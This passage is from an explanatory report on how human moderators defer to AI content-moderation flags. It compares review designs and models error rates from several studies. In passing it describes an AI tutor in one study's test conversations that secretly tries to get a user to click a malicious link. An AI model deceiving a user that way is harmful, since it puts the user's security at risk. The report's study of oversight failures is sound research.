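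Classifiers on the same platform are unlikely to be fully independent. They may share an underlying language model or have learned from the same reviewers' decisions. In the used-car experiment, all the verdicts came from one model, GPT-5.1, which received different information each time. Two moderation classifiers that had both learned to associate "kill" with threats would both wrongly flag the joke because of that word.

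Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate verdicts only when they disagree. This would keep agreement from falsely reassuring reviewers, but their results give no reason to think it would help reviewers catch errors. Participants may have ignored disagreement because nobody told them what it meant, and each explanation covered only one verdict without addressing the conflict. Participants also never found out whether their answers were right, so they couldn't learn how informative disagreement was.

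People don't always ignore disagreement. Mishra and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a conflicting second opinion made people rely less on an AI, whether or not the AI was right. Either response is a problem if disagreement is unrelated to accuracy. A platform could test this by having people who can't see the classifiers' results label two samples of flagged posts, one on which the classifiers agree and one on which they disagree. If 20% of flags were wrong when the classifiers agreed and 50% when they disagreed, the platform could give reviewers those figures to help them decide how much weight to give a second flag.

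## Which review procedures make people catch more wrong suggestions?

Explanations and highlights leave the basic procedure unchanged, because moderators still see the classifier's verdict and then decide whether to accept it. A platform could instead show them evidence without a verdict, ask for their judgment before revealing the flag, or have them decide in advance which flags to trust. A good procedure makes moderators more accurate when the classifier is wrong, barely lowers their accuracy when it is right, and fits into the time they have.

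### Showing evidence without a verdict

In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues tested nine ways of presenting an AI's work. The AI, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into factual claims, searched the web, picked out short quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The displays differed in which of these steps they showed. Each display went to a separate group of about 70 people recruited online, and a tenth group worked without help. The main comparison covers the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about, which are the ones a platform would be most likely to send to people.

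| What participants saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% (calculated) | 69.8% |

The quotations helped participants when the AI was right and did not significantly change their accuracy when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, participants did much worse than people with no help. A verdict shown with only a confidence score also significantly lowered accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong. A verdict shown alone had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance.

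Search results without selected quotations made no detectable difference, so the benefit seems to depend on the AI picking out the relevant passages. But its selection can also mislead reviewers, because quoting only one side of a story still suggests an answer.

Jain and colleagues note that their comparison is limited because they sorted sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right, not by whether its evidence was sound. When an AI finds the right passage but misreads it, people who see only the passage can still reach the right answer, while people who also see the verdict may repeat the mistake.

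On the figures in the table, hiding the AI's verdict and showing people only the quotations improves accuracy if the AI is right less than about 74% of the time, and reduces it if the AI is right more often. In a queue of 1,000 flags with 95% precision, people with the same accuracy as in the table would miss about 197 violations if they saw only the quotations and 133 if they also saw the verdict. But they would wrongly remove 18 innocent posts without the verdict and about 27 with it. The 74% is only illustrative, because accuracy on these hard sentences is a poor guide to accuracy on easy ones.

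All nine displays made people slower, and participants across the ten groups averaged about four minutes per sentence. Reviewers with a quota like TikTok's don't have that long, so this kind of evidence is more realistic for appeals and other cases that a platform already sends to specialists. Context such as the trailer above the joke about the television ending would be quicker to read than web sources.

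The quotations also no longer improved accuracy significantly in a later round, when people from the same pool had more experience of fact-checking. Unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences was 74.1%, and the full display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, lowered it to 70.0%. Professional moderators have far more practice at their task than these participants had at theirs, so selected evidence may help them little, and seeing the verdict may still make them less accurate.

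Paying for accuracy did not solve the problem. Some participants could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. On the sentences the AI got wrong, unaided people with this bonus scored 67.1%, against 61.4% for unaided people without it. But people with the bonus who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on these sentences than unaided people with the same bonus. This is stronger evidence than the emissions study, where a bonus also had no effect but might have been too small to matter.

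Another group saw the quotations, and the researchers collected enough answers to take a majority vote. Individuals judged 75.1% of the 280 sentences correctly, and the majority vote was correct on 84.5%. Using the majority's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave 91.3% accuracy across all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when the people had no help. Some of the gain over unaided people may come from practice, because earlier participants could join this round.

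### Weighing arguments for and against

Another approach, which the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023 as "Evaluative AI", is for the system to give evidence for and against each of several options rather than recommend one and defend it. The person then chooses.

Sekwenz and colleagues tested the idea on their mock social network. The group that saw a single highlighted provision of German law and the group that saw arguments for and against several each had 150 people, all members of the public and not moderators:

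| | Single suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right provision chosen when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Right provision chosen when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

When the researchers planted an error, they gave the wrong provision stronger supporting arguments and played down the other provisions, some of which had only placeholder text. Most participants still found the right provision.

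The 4.7-point loss in accuracy when the AI was right could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a loss of that size. If the loss is real, showing a single suggestion produces more correct answers overall than showing the arguments when the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. The arguments also added 32 seconds, or 16%, to the median time per report. That time included filling in a long legal form, so the percentage increase may be different for a moderator's quicker decisions.

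The planted errors came in three kinds. A post inciting hatred against foreigners shows the difference:

| Kind of error | Provision wrongly suggested | Odds of a right choice with arguments, relative to a single suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss: plausible but wrong | Public incitement to crime | 11 times as high |
| Overbreadth: related but too broad | Defamation of religions | About 4 times as high |
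| Out of scope: legally irrelevant | Forgery of data | No clear difference |

The last two entries follow from the published model. Sekwenz and colleagues say the advantage holds for all three kinds of error, but their model implies little or none for out-of-scope suggestions. This makes sense, because people can see that a hateful post is not a forged document without reading counterarguments. Arguments for and against seem to help most with subtler errors, like those people struggled to catch in the emissions study.

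The procedure did not lead participants to write better reasons for their reports than people with no AI help. When the suggestion was too broad, 91.7% of those who saw the arguments and 81.5% of those who saw a single suggestion chose a severe penalty such as removing the post, a difference that could be due to chance. Sekwenz and colleagues treat these choices as over-removal, but the posts were illegal, so removal may often have been the right response.

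A bigger limitation for moderation is that the planted errors were only about which law a post broke, not whether it broke one. The feed contained ten harmless posts, but the researchers excluded from the analysis anyone who reported them. The experiment therefore can't show whether arguments for and against would lead a reviewer to clear a harmless post. It also gives no accuracy figure for people working without suggestions, so some of the mistakes people made with a single suggestion may not have been due to deference.

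A moderator might see the comment about the television ending alongside one argument that it states an intent to kill and another that it is unlikely to be a serious threat because it depends on someone spoiling a plot. An explanation that supports only the flag leaves out the second argument. A model that could reliably write that argument would probably have been less likely to flag the joke in the first place, but reviewers can see from even a weak counterargument that they have a decision to make.

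### Two likely answers, or many small questions

Offering several answers does not have the same effect as arguing about them. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people the two answers that the model GPT-5-mini considered most likely, each with a brief explanation. The questions came from tests of reading, reasoning, factual knowledge and the detection of deceptive AI assistants. A separate group worked with questions that the model had split into smaller ones. The comparison covers 122 questions on which the model had low confidence:

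| | Accuracy when the AI was right (46 questions) | Accuracy when the AI was wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two likely answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Question split into subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

The two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right but by only 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, where it was wrong. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, citing as support that participants adopted a suggestion 61% of the time even when the model was wrong. Jain and colleagues used a stricter test, under which people overrely only if help makes them do worse than they would alone. By that test there was no overreliance, because participants did slightly better with help even on the questions the model got wrong.

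The order of the answers also mattered. Xu and colleagues noticed that people sometimes rejected the model's help even when its second answer was correct, apparently because they had anchored on the first. A platform that showed reviewers "threat" and "joke" as the two most likely labels might therefore still push them towards whichever came first.

Splitting the question avoided the lopsided gain only because it produced no significant gain at all. The model divided each question into about nine subtasks, answered those it was confident about and passed the rest, about a fifth, to a person. It then combined all the answers into a final one. The researchers suggest that people relied less on the model because they could not see its answers, but they also describe a screen that showed the AI's proposed answer with each subtask. The study therefore gives little reason to credit the result to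 independent judgment.

The method failed on every question about deceptive assistants, the part of the study closest to moderation. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to make the user click on a malicious link. The model split it into ten questions about gardening, the topic of the conversation, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Something similar could happen to the joke about the television ending. The answer to both "Does the comment mention killing?" and "Is it addressed to someone?" is yes, and a program that combined those answers would label the comment a threat, because recognizing the joke requires reading the whole sentence.

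### Judging before seeing the flag

Reviewers cannot copy a flag if they have to decide before seeing it. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos as evidence that deciding first can reduce overreliance. The participants' task was to choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Designs that made them think first, including one that required an initial answer, reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but participants liked the most effective designs least.

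Forcing an initial answer does not stop people from changing it afterwards. Suppose that the reviewers in the earlier worked example judged each post first and then changed their minds as often as the people in Berger and colleagues' data, who kept their own answer in 80% of disagreements when the AI was wrong and 66% when it was right:

| Errors per 1,000 flagged posts | 60% precision | 95% precision |
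|---|---|---|
| Reviewers never see the flags | 140 | 105 |
| Reviewers decide first, then see the flags and may change their minds | 184 | 81 |
| Reviewers approve every flag | 400 | 50 |

With the less precise classifier, revealing the flag increases total errors even after an independent first judgment, because it prevents 20 missed violations but leads reviewers to remove 64 more innocent posts. Revealing it reduces total errors only when the classifier's precision is above about 82%. Below that, a platform would do better to keep the first judgment. The threshold depends on how often people change their minds after seeing the flag, which a platform would have to measure among its own moderators.

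The extra time could be modest, because reviewers would need to see the flag and reconsider only when it disagrees with their first judgment. In the example, that happens for 38% of posts at 60% precision and 13.5% at 95%. A platform could also send those posts to a second reviewer instead.

Asking reviewers to judge first also shows how often they disagree with the classifier when they can't see its output, and their first answers are safer to use as training labels. *WhoSaidIt* hid its model's labels at first for a similar reason. But neither Buçinca's experiment nor Berger's data shows whether the procedure works on a queue of flagged posts, where reviewers know that every post was flagged even if the flag is hidden, or for people who have to meet a quota.

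### Deciding in advance which flags to trust

Moderators can also judge the classifier before it flags anything, which Lai and colleagues call conditional delegation. A moderator looks through comments containing a certain word, checks how well the classifier handles them, and decides whether to trust it on such comments. The software then acts on a comment only if it contains a chosen word and the classifier labels it toxic.

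Many Reddit moderators already write simpler rules for AutoModerator, a tool that can act on every comment containing a listed word. Such a rule would make no sense for "you", but a conditional rule for "you" worked well on Wikipedia comments because the model could usually tell personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word.

The researchers let a version of the model report comments on a Reddit forum, but the moderators asked them to shut it down because it raised too many false alarms. This gave the researchers a practical reason to look for something better than the model alone. Raising the threshold would not have solved the problem, since even a threshold of 0.93 gave a precision of only 58% in a test on Reddit comments.

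In the experiment, 240 crowdworkers wrote at least ten rules each. Half worked with Wikipedia comments, on which the researchers had trained the model, and half with Reddit comments, which were not in its training data. In each group, a quarter wrote plain keyword rules without seeing the model's answers, and the rest wrote conditional rules with different amounts of information about the model.

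The conditional rules had higher precision than the model alone on both sites. They also had higher precision than plain keyword rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit, because the model was much weaker there and a few slurs were enough to identify toxic comments well. Deciding when to trust a classifier is therefore most useful when the classifier is already fairly good, and a platform that applies a third-party model to its own users may gain less.

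Some participants also saw a list of the words that most often influenced the model. They wrote rules faster, but on Reddit their combined rules were less precise than plain keyword rules. The list included a common swear word that Reddit users often write without attacking anyone, and many participants adopted it as a rule. Here, anchoring affected the rules people wrote rather than their judgments of individual posts. A bad rule can do more damage than a single bad decision because the software applies it to every matching comment.

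Participants spent about ten minutes on rules that could apply to thousands of comments, which is little time compared with reviewing posts one by one. But the rules cover only comments that contain the chosen words, and the researchers measured precision and coverage without trying to find every toxic comment. People can raise precision by choosing only a few safe words. The rules prevent some wrong flags from taking effect, but the experiment can't show whether they make reviewers better at catching mistakes, because nobody in it reviewed individual flags.

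A rule that lets the software act without reviewers should cover only flags that are right at least 89% of the time, because below that precision the reviewers in the worked example make fewer errors than automatic approval. If a rule covers 500 of the 1,000 flags and only 80% of those are right, the software removes 100 innocent posts. Only 40% of the other 500 flags are then right, and reviewers working alone on them remove another 60 innocent posts. The total is 160 wrong removals, twice as many as if the reviewers had judged all 1,000 flags, though they do half the work.

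A keyword rule to trust the model on comments containing "kill" also can't separate the joke about the television ending from a real threat. The moderator might notice this while looking through examples and leave "kill" off the list, so that people would review flags on those comments.

### Sending disputed posts to a panel

Vinay Koshy and colleagues built *Venire* (2024), a system for Reddit moderators that uses a model trained on moderation logs to predict which posts moderators are likely to disagree about. It sends those posts to several people and the rest to one person. The researchers tested it on two datasets and had moderators use it on real cases while thinking aloud. They found that it made decisions more consistent and revealed disagreements.

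The participants were working volunteer moderators, which is rare in this literature. But the study did not test whether panels catch more wrong flags. Consistency is not the same as accuracy, since a team that always follows the classifier is perfectly consistent even when the classifier is wrong.

This is also a weakness in using past disagreements to choose which cases get a second reviewer. If moderators could see the classifier's flags when they made the logged decisions, a wrong flag that misled all of them would leave no disagreement in the logs. A model trained on those logs would send similar posts to a single reviewer, even though they most need a second opinion, unless the platform collected some of its training decisions without showing flags.

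Panels, like the crowdworkers' majority votes, offer little protection if everyone has seen the same suggestion. In the worked example, a reviewer who can't see flags upholds 20% of wrong ones. A panel of three such reviewers, deciding by majority vote, upholds about 10% if their mistakes are independent. Reviewers who copy a quarter of the flags each uphold 40% of wrong ones, and a panel of three still upholds about 35%. Hiding the flag from one reviewer would therefore catch more wrong flags than adding two reviewers who can see it. These figures overstate the benefit of a panel, because hard posts tend to mislead several people at once.

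Voting is least useful on the most disputed posts. If half of a moderation team would remove a post and half would keep it, a vote among three of them is equally likely to go either way. A panel that discusses the post may do better, because one member can point out context that the others missed, such as a trailer posted above a joke.

The added work depends on how many posts go to three people instead of one. Doing this for 5% of a queue adds 10% to the number of individual reviews, and doing it for every post would triple the number. Any discussion would take additional time.

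### Planting known errors in the queue

A platform can also deliberately add wrong flags to the queue to see whether reviewers overturn them. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, which measures how attentive screeners are and keeps them from going weeks without seeing a threat.

People may search less carefully when what they are looking for is rare. In a visual search experiment published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found that people missed 7% of targets that appeared in half of the images, but 30% of targets that appeared in only 1%. Wrong flags are rare when a classifier is very precise, so a reviewer who has confirmed forty correct flags in a row may no longer be looking for mistakes.

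Planted errors would also fix a flaw in accuracy targets. When 95% of flags are correct, a reviewer who approves every flag unread outscores the independent reviewers in the worked example. If the platform adds 50 planted wrong flags to 1,000 ordinary ones and scores them all together, the reviewer who approves everything still scores higher, at about 90.5% to 89%. If it scores the planted flags separately, that reviewer gets 0% and the independent reviewers get 80%.

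A hundred planted flags would be enough to estimate a reviewer's detection rate to within about 8 percentage points. If one post in a hundred is a plant and the reviewer handles 172 posts an hour, the target TikTok workers reported, the reviewer would need about 58 hours to get through a hundred plants. The plants would add only about 1% to the work.

The planted posts have to resemble the classifier's real mistakes. Obvious errors, such as a nudity flag on a photograph of a car, would mainly test whether reviewers are paying attention at all. It would be better to use posts that the classifier flagged and that experienced people cleared without seeing the flag. The platform would also have to keep reviewers' decisions on these posts from affecting real users.

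Calabrese and colleagues and Sekwenz and colleagues both planted errors to measure what people caught, not to train them, so they did not test whether planted errors make moderators more careful. Testing that would require a second group of moderators who see no planted errors, and a comparison of how both groups handle the classifier's own mistakes. The trial would also need to count the correct flags moderators reject, because reviewers who expect planted errors may start clearing real threats.

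## How much protection does human review give once reviewers partly defer?

Planted errors and second opinions take up reviewers' time, which is scarce on large platforms. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites 2023 figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts a month for each reviewer. Designers therefore try to send reviewers the posts on which they are most likely to help. To predict how well such a system will work, designers have to assume how accurate reviewers are, and the simplest assumption is that they are always right.

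### Choosing which posts people see

*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* defines review efficiency as the share of posts sent to people that the classifier would have got wrong. If reviewers never err,

joint accuracy = classifier's accuracy + α × review efficiency

where α is the share of all posts that reviewers have time for. Suppose a classifier is right about 92% of posts, the platform sends 10% of posts to people, and the classifier would have got 40% of those wrong. Joint accuracy is then 96%.

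Using comments from Wikipedia discussions and news sites, the researchers compared sending reviewers the highest-scoring comments with sending them those scored closest to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain. Sending the uncertain comments gave better overall results at every review capacity they tested, from 0.1% to 20% of comments. It also lets reviewers raise recall by catching violations that scored just below the threshold, which a queue of only flagged comments leaves out.

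No people took part in the test, and the formula needs two changes to describe real reviewers, who make mistakes and sometimes copy:

joint accuracy = classifier's accuracy + α(1 − k)[E·c − (1 − E)·e]

Here k is the copying rate and E is the review efficiency. When reviewers judge for themselves, c is the share of the classifier's mistakes that they correct, and e is the share of its right answers that they overturn. If c is 0.8 and e is 0.1, joint accuracy in the example is 94.6% without copying and just under 94% when k is 0.25. With copying, review adds about 2 percentage points instead of the expected 4. Copying accounts for about a third of the shortfall, and ordinary human error accounts for the rest.

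### When the queue fills up

Reviewers' time also varies from hour to hour. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook built to plan its review queues. It replays past posts with reviewers' schedules and skills, so managers can test changes before making them. In one example, moving a queue to reviewers in Texas raised the share of reviewers' time in use from 96.4% to 99.6% and the average time to a decision from about 3 minutes to 22.

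The simulator's main outputs include queue length and the number of posts reviewers get through. Copying looks like an improvement on these measures because a reviewer who instantly copies a quarter of the flags gets through a third more posts in the same time.

In their paper, now titled *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*, Lykouris and Weng work out mathematically which posts should join the queue for human review. Their system has data on a post's type, meaning the features available to the classifier, but not on whether that particular post is harmful. It estimates the total harm, over the time people will view the post, of leaving the decision to the classifier. It sends the post to a reviewer if this harm outweighs the delay to other posts, which it estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. The same post might therefore go to a reviewer on a quiet morning but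 not on a busy evening, whereas a fixed threshold would treat it the same way both times.

Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers see a post's true harm and reverse every wrong decision. If reviewers sometimes defer instead, their errors affect both the posts they review and the classifier, which is trained on their decisions. Suppose that 45% of comments containing "I will kill you" are real threats, that wrongly removing a comment is as bad as wrongly leaving one up, and that the classifier removes all such comments. Accurate labels would train it to leave them up. But reviewers who copy a quarter of its answers, and are otherwise perfect, would label about 59% of the comments as threats (25% + 75% × 45%), so the classifier would keep removing them. Collecting more labels of this kind would not help. The same would happen with any type of post the classifier flags if between a third and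 a half of those posts are violations.

### Predicting when a language model will err

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a small statistical model to predict whether a language model's moderation decision is right. This predictor combines the probabilities of the possible answers, the language model's stated confidence, and whether the language model labeled the evidence or the policy inconclusive. A decision that seems likely to be wrong goes to a person.

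In a test on labelled English texts, the method sent 148 (16%) of GPT-4o-mini's decisions to people, while the best simpler method sent 331. Bachar and colleagues put the total cost of errors and reviews at $38 with their method, $132 with the simpler one and $127 with no review.

The $38 depends on reviewers catching every error they receive. The formula behind it also counts the saving from each caught error twice, once by leaving the error out of the total and again by subtracting its cost from the cost of the review. Bachar and colleagues estimate that a review costs 0.64 times as much as an undetected error, so reviews recover their cost only if at least 64% of them correct an error. Their published scores imply that about 100 of the 148 decisions (68%) were wrong, so even reviewers who caught every error would barely recover the cost of the reviews.

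The table recalculates the saving without the double count. The fallible reviewers correct 80% of wrong decisions and overturn 10% of right ones when they judge for themselves. Each figure is a multiple of the cost of one undetected error:

| Reviewers | Net saving if a review costs 0.64 of an error | Net saving if a review costs 0.4 of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 5 | 41 |
| Fallible, no copying | −20 | 16 |
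| Fallible, copying rate 0.25 | −38 | −3 |

At the lowest cost Bachar and colleagues considered, copying is enough to turn a saving into a small loss. Their method may still choose better posts to review than simpler methods. But a platform would need to measure its reviewers before concluding the reviews are worth paying for.

### A simulation of hate speech on Twitter

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of what people and classifiers could achieve together. Three native speakers labelled each of 540,000 tweets, sampled from all public tweets posted during 24 hours in September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought Twitter. About 0.29% were hateful, and 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months later.

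No classifier the researchers tested identified hate reliably, but about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest hate scores. The researchers therefore simulated a system in which people review tweets ranked by a combination of hate score and early engagement, such as likes and replies.

They took the number of moderators for each language from the company's 2023 report to the EU and assumed that 31% of them worked on hate speech. Each moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, and three people review every tweet, so 300 moderators get through 80,000 tweets a day. The main outcome is the share of engagement with hateful tweets that prompt removal would prevent:

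| Staffing | Engagement with hate prevented | Annual cost as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| As reported, average of six languages | 24.5% | – |
| 21,665 moderators, three per tweet, eight languages | 80% | 7.9% |
| 7,222 moderators, one per tweet, eight languages | 80% | 2.6% |

Results varied widely by language around the 24.5% average. At reported staffing levels, reviewers achieved meaningful reductions in English, French and German but almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Reviewers also reached a smaller share of the hateful tweets themselves, from about 1% in Spanish to 25% in German. Most hateful tweets receive no early engagement, so a system that ranks by engagement can ignore them.

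Tonneau and colleagues assume that reviewers remove every hateful tweet they receive before more people see it. Their calculation includes the time of three reviewers per tweet but not their decisions, so one reviewer per tweet achieves the same 80% at a third of the cost. Real reviewers would often disagree, as the people who labelled the tweets did.

Deference would not lower the 24.5%. A reviewer who removed every tweet in the queue would achieve it exactly, because the simulation doesn't count wrong removals. These could be numerous. If half of all hateful tweets are in the top 3.2%, only about 4.5% of the tweets in that group are hateful. The next table shows what would happen to a million tweets if panels of three voted on the top 3.2%, with each member as accurate as the reviewers in the 1,000-post example:

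| Per million tweets | Hateful tweets removed | Other tweets removed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic removal of the top 3.2% | 1,450 | 30,550 |
| Panel, no copying | 1,410 | 3,180 |
| Panel, copying rate 0.25 for each member | 1,430 | 10,750 |

Copying adds about 20 hateful tweets to the removals, along with more than 7,000 that are not hateful. Real panels would probably do better, because many of the non-hateful tweets are easy to clear and reviewers would soon learn that most of the queue is harmless. The greater danger in such a queue may be overlooking the rare hateful tweet.

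### What a second reviewer adds

Tonneau and colleagues suggest that multiple independent reviews can keep human error low, but reviewers who see the same flag are not fully independent. If two reviewers judge each flagged post and either can clear it, a wrong flag survives only if both uphold it.

Unaided reviewers clear 80% of wrong flags, so each upholds 20%, and both uphold 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. With a copying rate of 0.25, each reviewer clears only 60% of wrong flags and upholds 40%. If the two copy on separate occasions, for instance because they get tired at different times, 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, survive. If they copy on the same posts, all the wrong flags in that quarter survive, along with 4% of the rest:

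0.25 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.28

| | Wrong flags that survive | Violations cleared by mistake | Errors per 1,000 flags at 60% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, no copying | 20% | 10% | 140 |
| One reviewer, copying | 40% | 7.5% | 205 |
| Two reviewers, no copying | 4% | 19% | 130 |
| Two reviewers, copying on separate occasions | 16% | 14% | 151 |
| Two reviewers, copying on the same posts | 28% | 14% | 198 |

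When both reviewers defer to the classifier on the same posts, adding the second reviewer doubles the work but only reduces total errors from 205 to 198. At least 25% of wrong flags would still survive review, no matter how many reviewers were added.

No study has measured which kind of copying is more common among moderators. Fatigue and haste should lead moderators to copy flags at different times, but a flag that is persuasive in itself should influence everyone who sees it. The threat label on the joke about the television ending is probably persuasive in this way, because the comment does contain the words "I will kill you".

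Even the 4% figure assumes that the reviewers' own mistakes are unrelated. Berger and colleagues' data suggest otherwise, since people often gave the same wrong answer as an AI whose answer they had not seen. If the same posts mislead both reviewers, 20% of wrong flags survive even without copying.

### Why the hardest posts are a special case

A reviewer's average accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy on a queue of hard posts. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this by asking 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. The researchers used only photographs that an AI had passed to people because it was uncertain, and chose them so that the AI was right about exactly half.

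The pictures the AI got wrong were also harder for people. When they couldn't see its prediction, they correctly classified 66.3% of the pictures it got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. Seeing the prediction raised their agreement with it by 11.6 percentage points when they had little confidence in their own answer, but only 4.5 points when they had more.

Hard cases can make reviewers less accurate on their own and more likely to copy the AI, and these effects compound. On pictures that the AI had got wrong, showing people only its prediction lowered their accuracy to 41.9%, from an average of 50.6% in the other conditions. On pictures it had got right, the prediction added only about 5 points, because people already tended to agree with it. If the hardest posts affected moderators in the same way, they might clear 60% of wrong flags on their own instead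 of 80%, and their copying rate might rise from 0.25 to 0.4. They would clear only 36% of wrong flags as a result. Hard posts may still be the best use of moderators' time, since the classifier makes few mistakes on easy ones, but the benefit would be much smaller than their average performance suggests.

Hiding the AI's prediction worked for Bondi and colleagues. Participants scored highest, at 61.9%, when the screen told them that the AI had passed the picture to them but not what it had predicted. They scored 58.4% with no message. The researchers suggest that the message led people to concentrate harder.

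A study of clinicians had a less encouraging result. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat simulated patients who might have any combination of three illnesses. An AI gave a score for each illness. For some of the clinicians, the system hid the scores that were wrong, along with a few right ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The results cover only the illnesses for which the AI's score was one of those chosen for hiding:

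| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong scores shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Wrong scores hidden | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the AI's wrong scores stopped it from causing unnecessary treatments, but clinicians still missed more illnesses than they did without any AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing score as a sign that the illness was absent, although everyone in this group had confirmed that it did not mean this. Clinicians always reviewed the cases without AI first, so tiredness during the later cases may also have contributed.

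Moderators may judge hard cases differently when they can see the AI's output. For example, if a post is marked "nudity: unlikely" and "threat: no prediction", the missing prediction could lead a moderator to overlook a real threat. Designers who calculate the benefit of sending hard cases to people usually assume that those people will judge as if there were no AI.

### Audits that share the reviewer's bias

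A platform might hope that audits will reveal any deference, but auditors who can see the flags may defer to them too. Of the 160 innocent posts that the copying reviewers remove in the 1,000-post example, they copied the flag on 100 and misjudged the other 60 on their own. Suppose auditors are as accurate as unaided reviewers, and their own mistakes are unrelated to those of the reviewers:

| Auditors who | Wrong removals found, of 160 |
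|---|---|
| Have not seen the flags | 128 |
| See the flags and copy on separate occasions | 96 |
| See the flags and copy on the same posts as the reviewers | 48 |

In the last row, every mistake that reviewers copied from the classifier passes the audit. The audit can still find mistakes that reviewers made on their own, so a platform might conclude that its reviewers need better training when most of the wrong removals came from copying the classifier.

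Such audits also make the classifier look better than it is, just as labels from a reviewer who copied it raised its apparent precision from 60% to 71.5%. Schroeder and colleagues warn that more and more systems ask people only to approve a model's output. A platform that planned its staffing around the inflated figure would conclude that review catches fewer mistakes than it could, and might send people fewer posts. If a program like the one Bachar and colleagues built learned from these labels, it would also stop sending such posts to people.

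Hiding both the flag and the first reviewer's decision from auditors would avoid most of this. It should also add little work, because an audit covers only a small sample of posts.

### Is partial deference better than full automation?

Designers can reply that imperfect review can still be worth having. Copying the classifier gives the same result as having no reviewer, while the reviewer's independent judgments are as useful as before. A copying rate of 0.25 therefore removes a quarter of the benefit but can't by itself make review worse than automation. In the 1,000-post example, the copying reviewers still make about half as many errors as automatic removal would. In the Twitter example, panels whose members copy remove about a third as many harmless tweets as automatic removal does.

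Tonneau and colleagues likewise argue from their data that automation without people would leave more hate online and remove more legitimate speech. GPT-5.1, the strongest language model they tested, found a large share of the hate, but most of the tweets it flagged were not hateful. That model is about a year old in late 2026, and better ones weaken the argument. In the worked example, once precision exceeds the break-even point of 89%, approving every flag produces fewer errors than review, however often reviewers copy the classifier.

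The reply also assumes that the platform would otherwise have removed every flagged post. Without reviewers, a cautious platform might leave all 1,000 posts up. It would miss 600 violations but keep the 160 innocent posts that the copying reviewers remove. Platforms often set lower thresholds because they expect people to check the flags, as Google did when it accepted a precision of only 40% for suggestions. If those reviewers partly defer, users can lose more innocent posts than on a platform without reviewers that acts only on its most certain flags.
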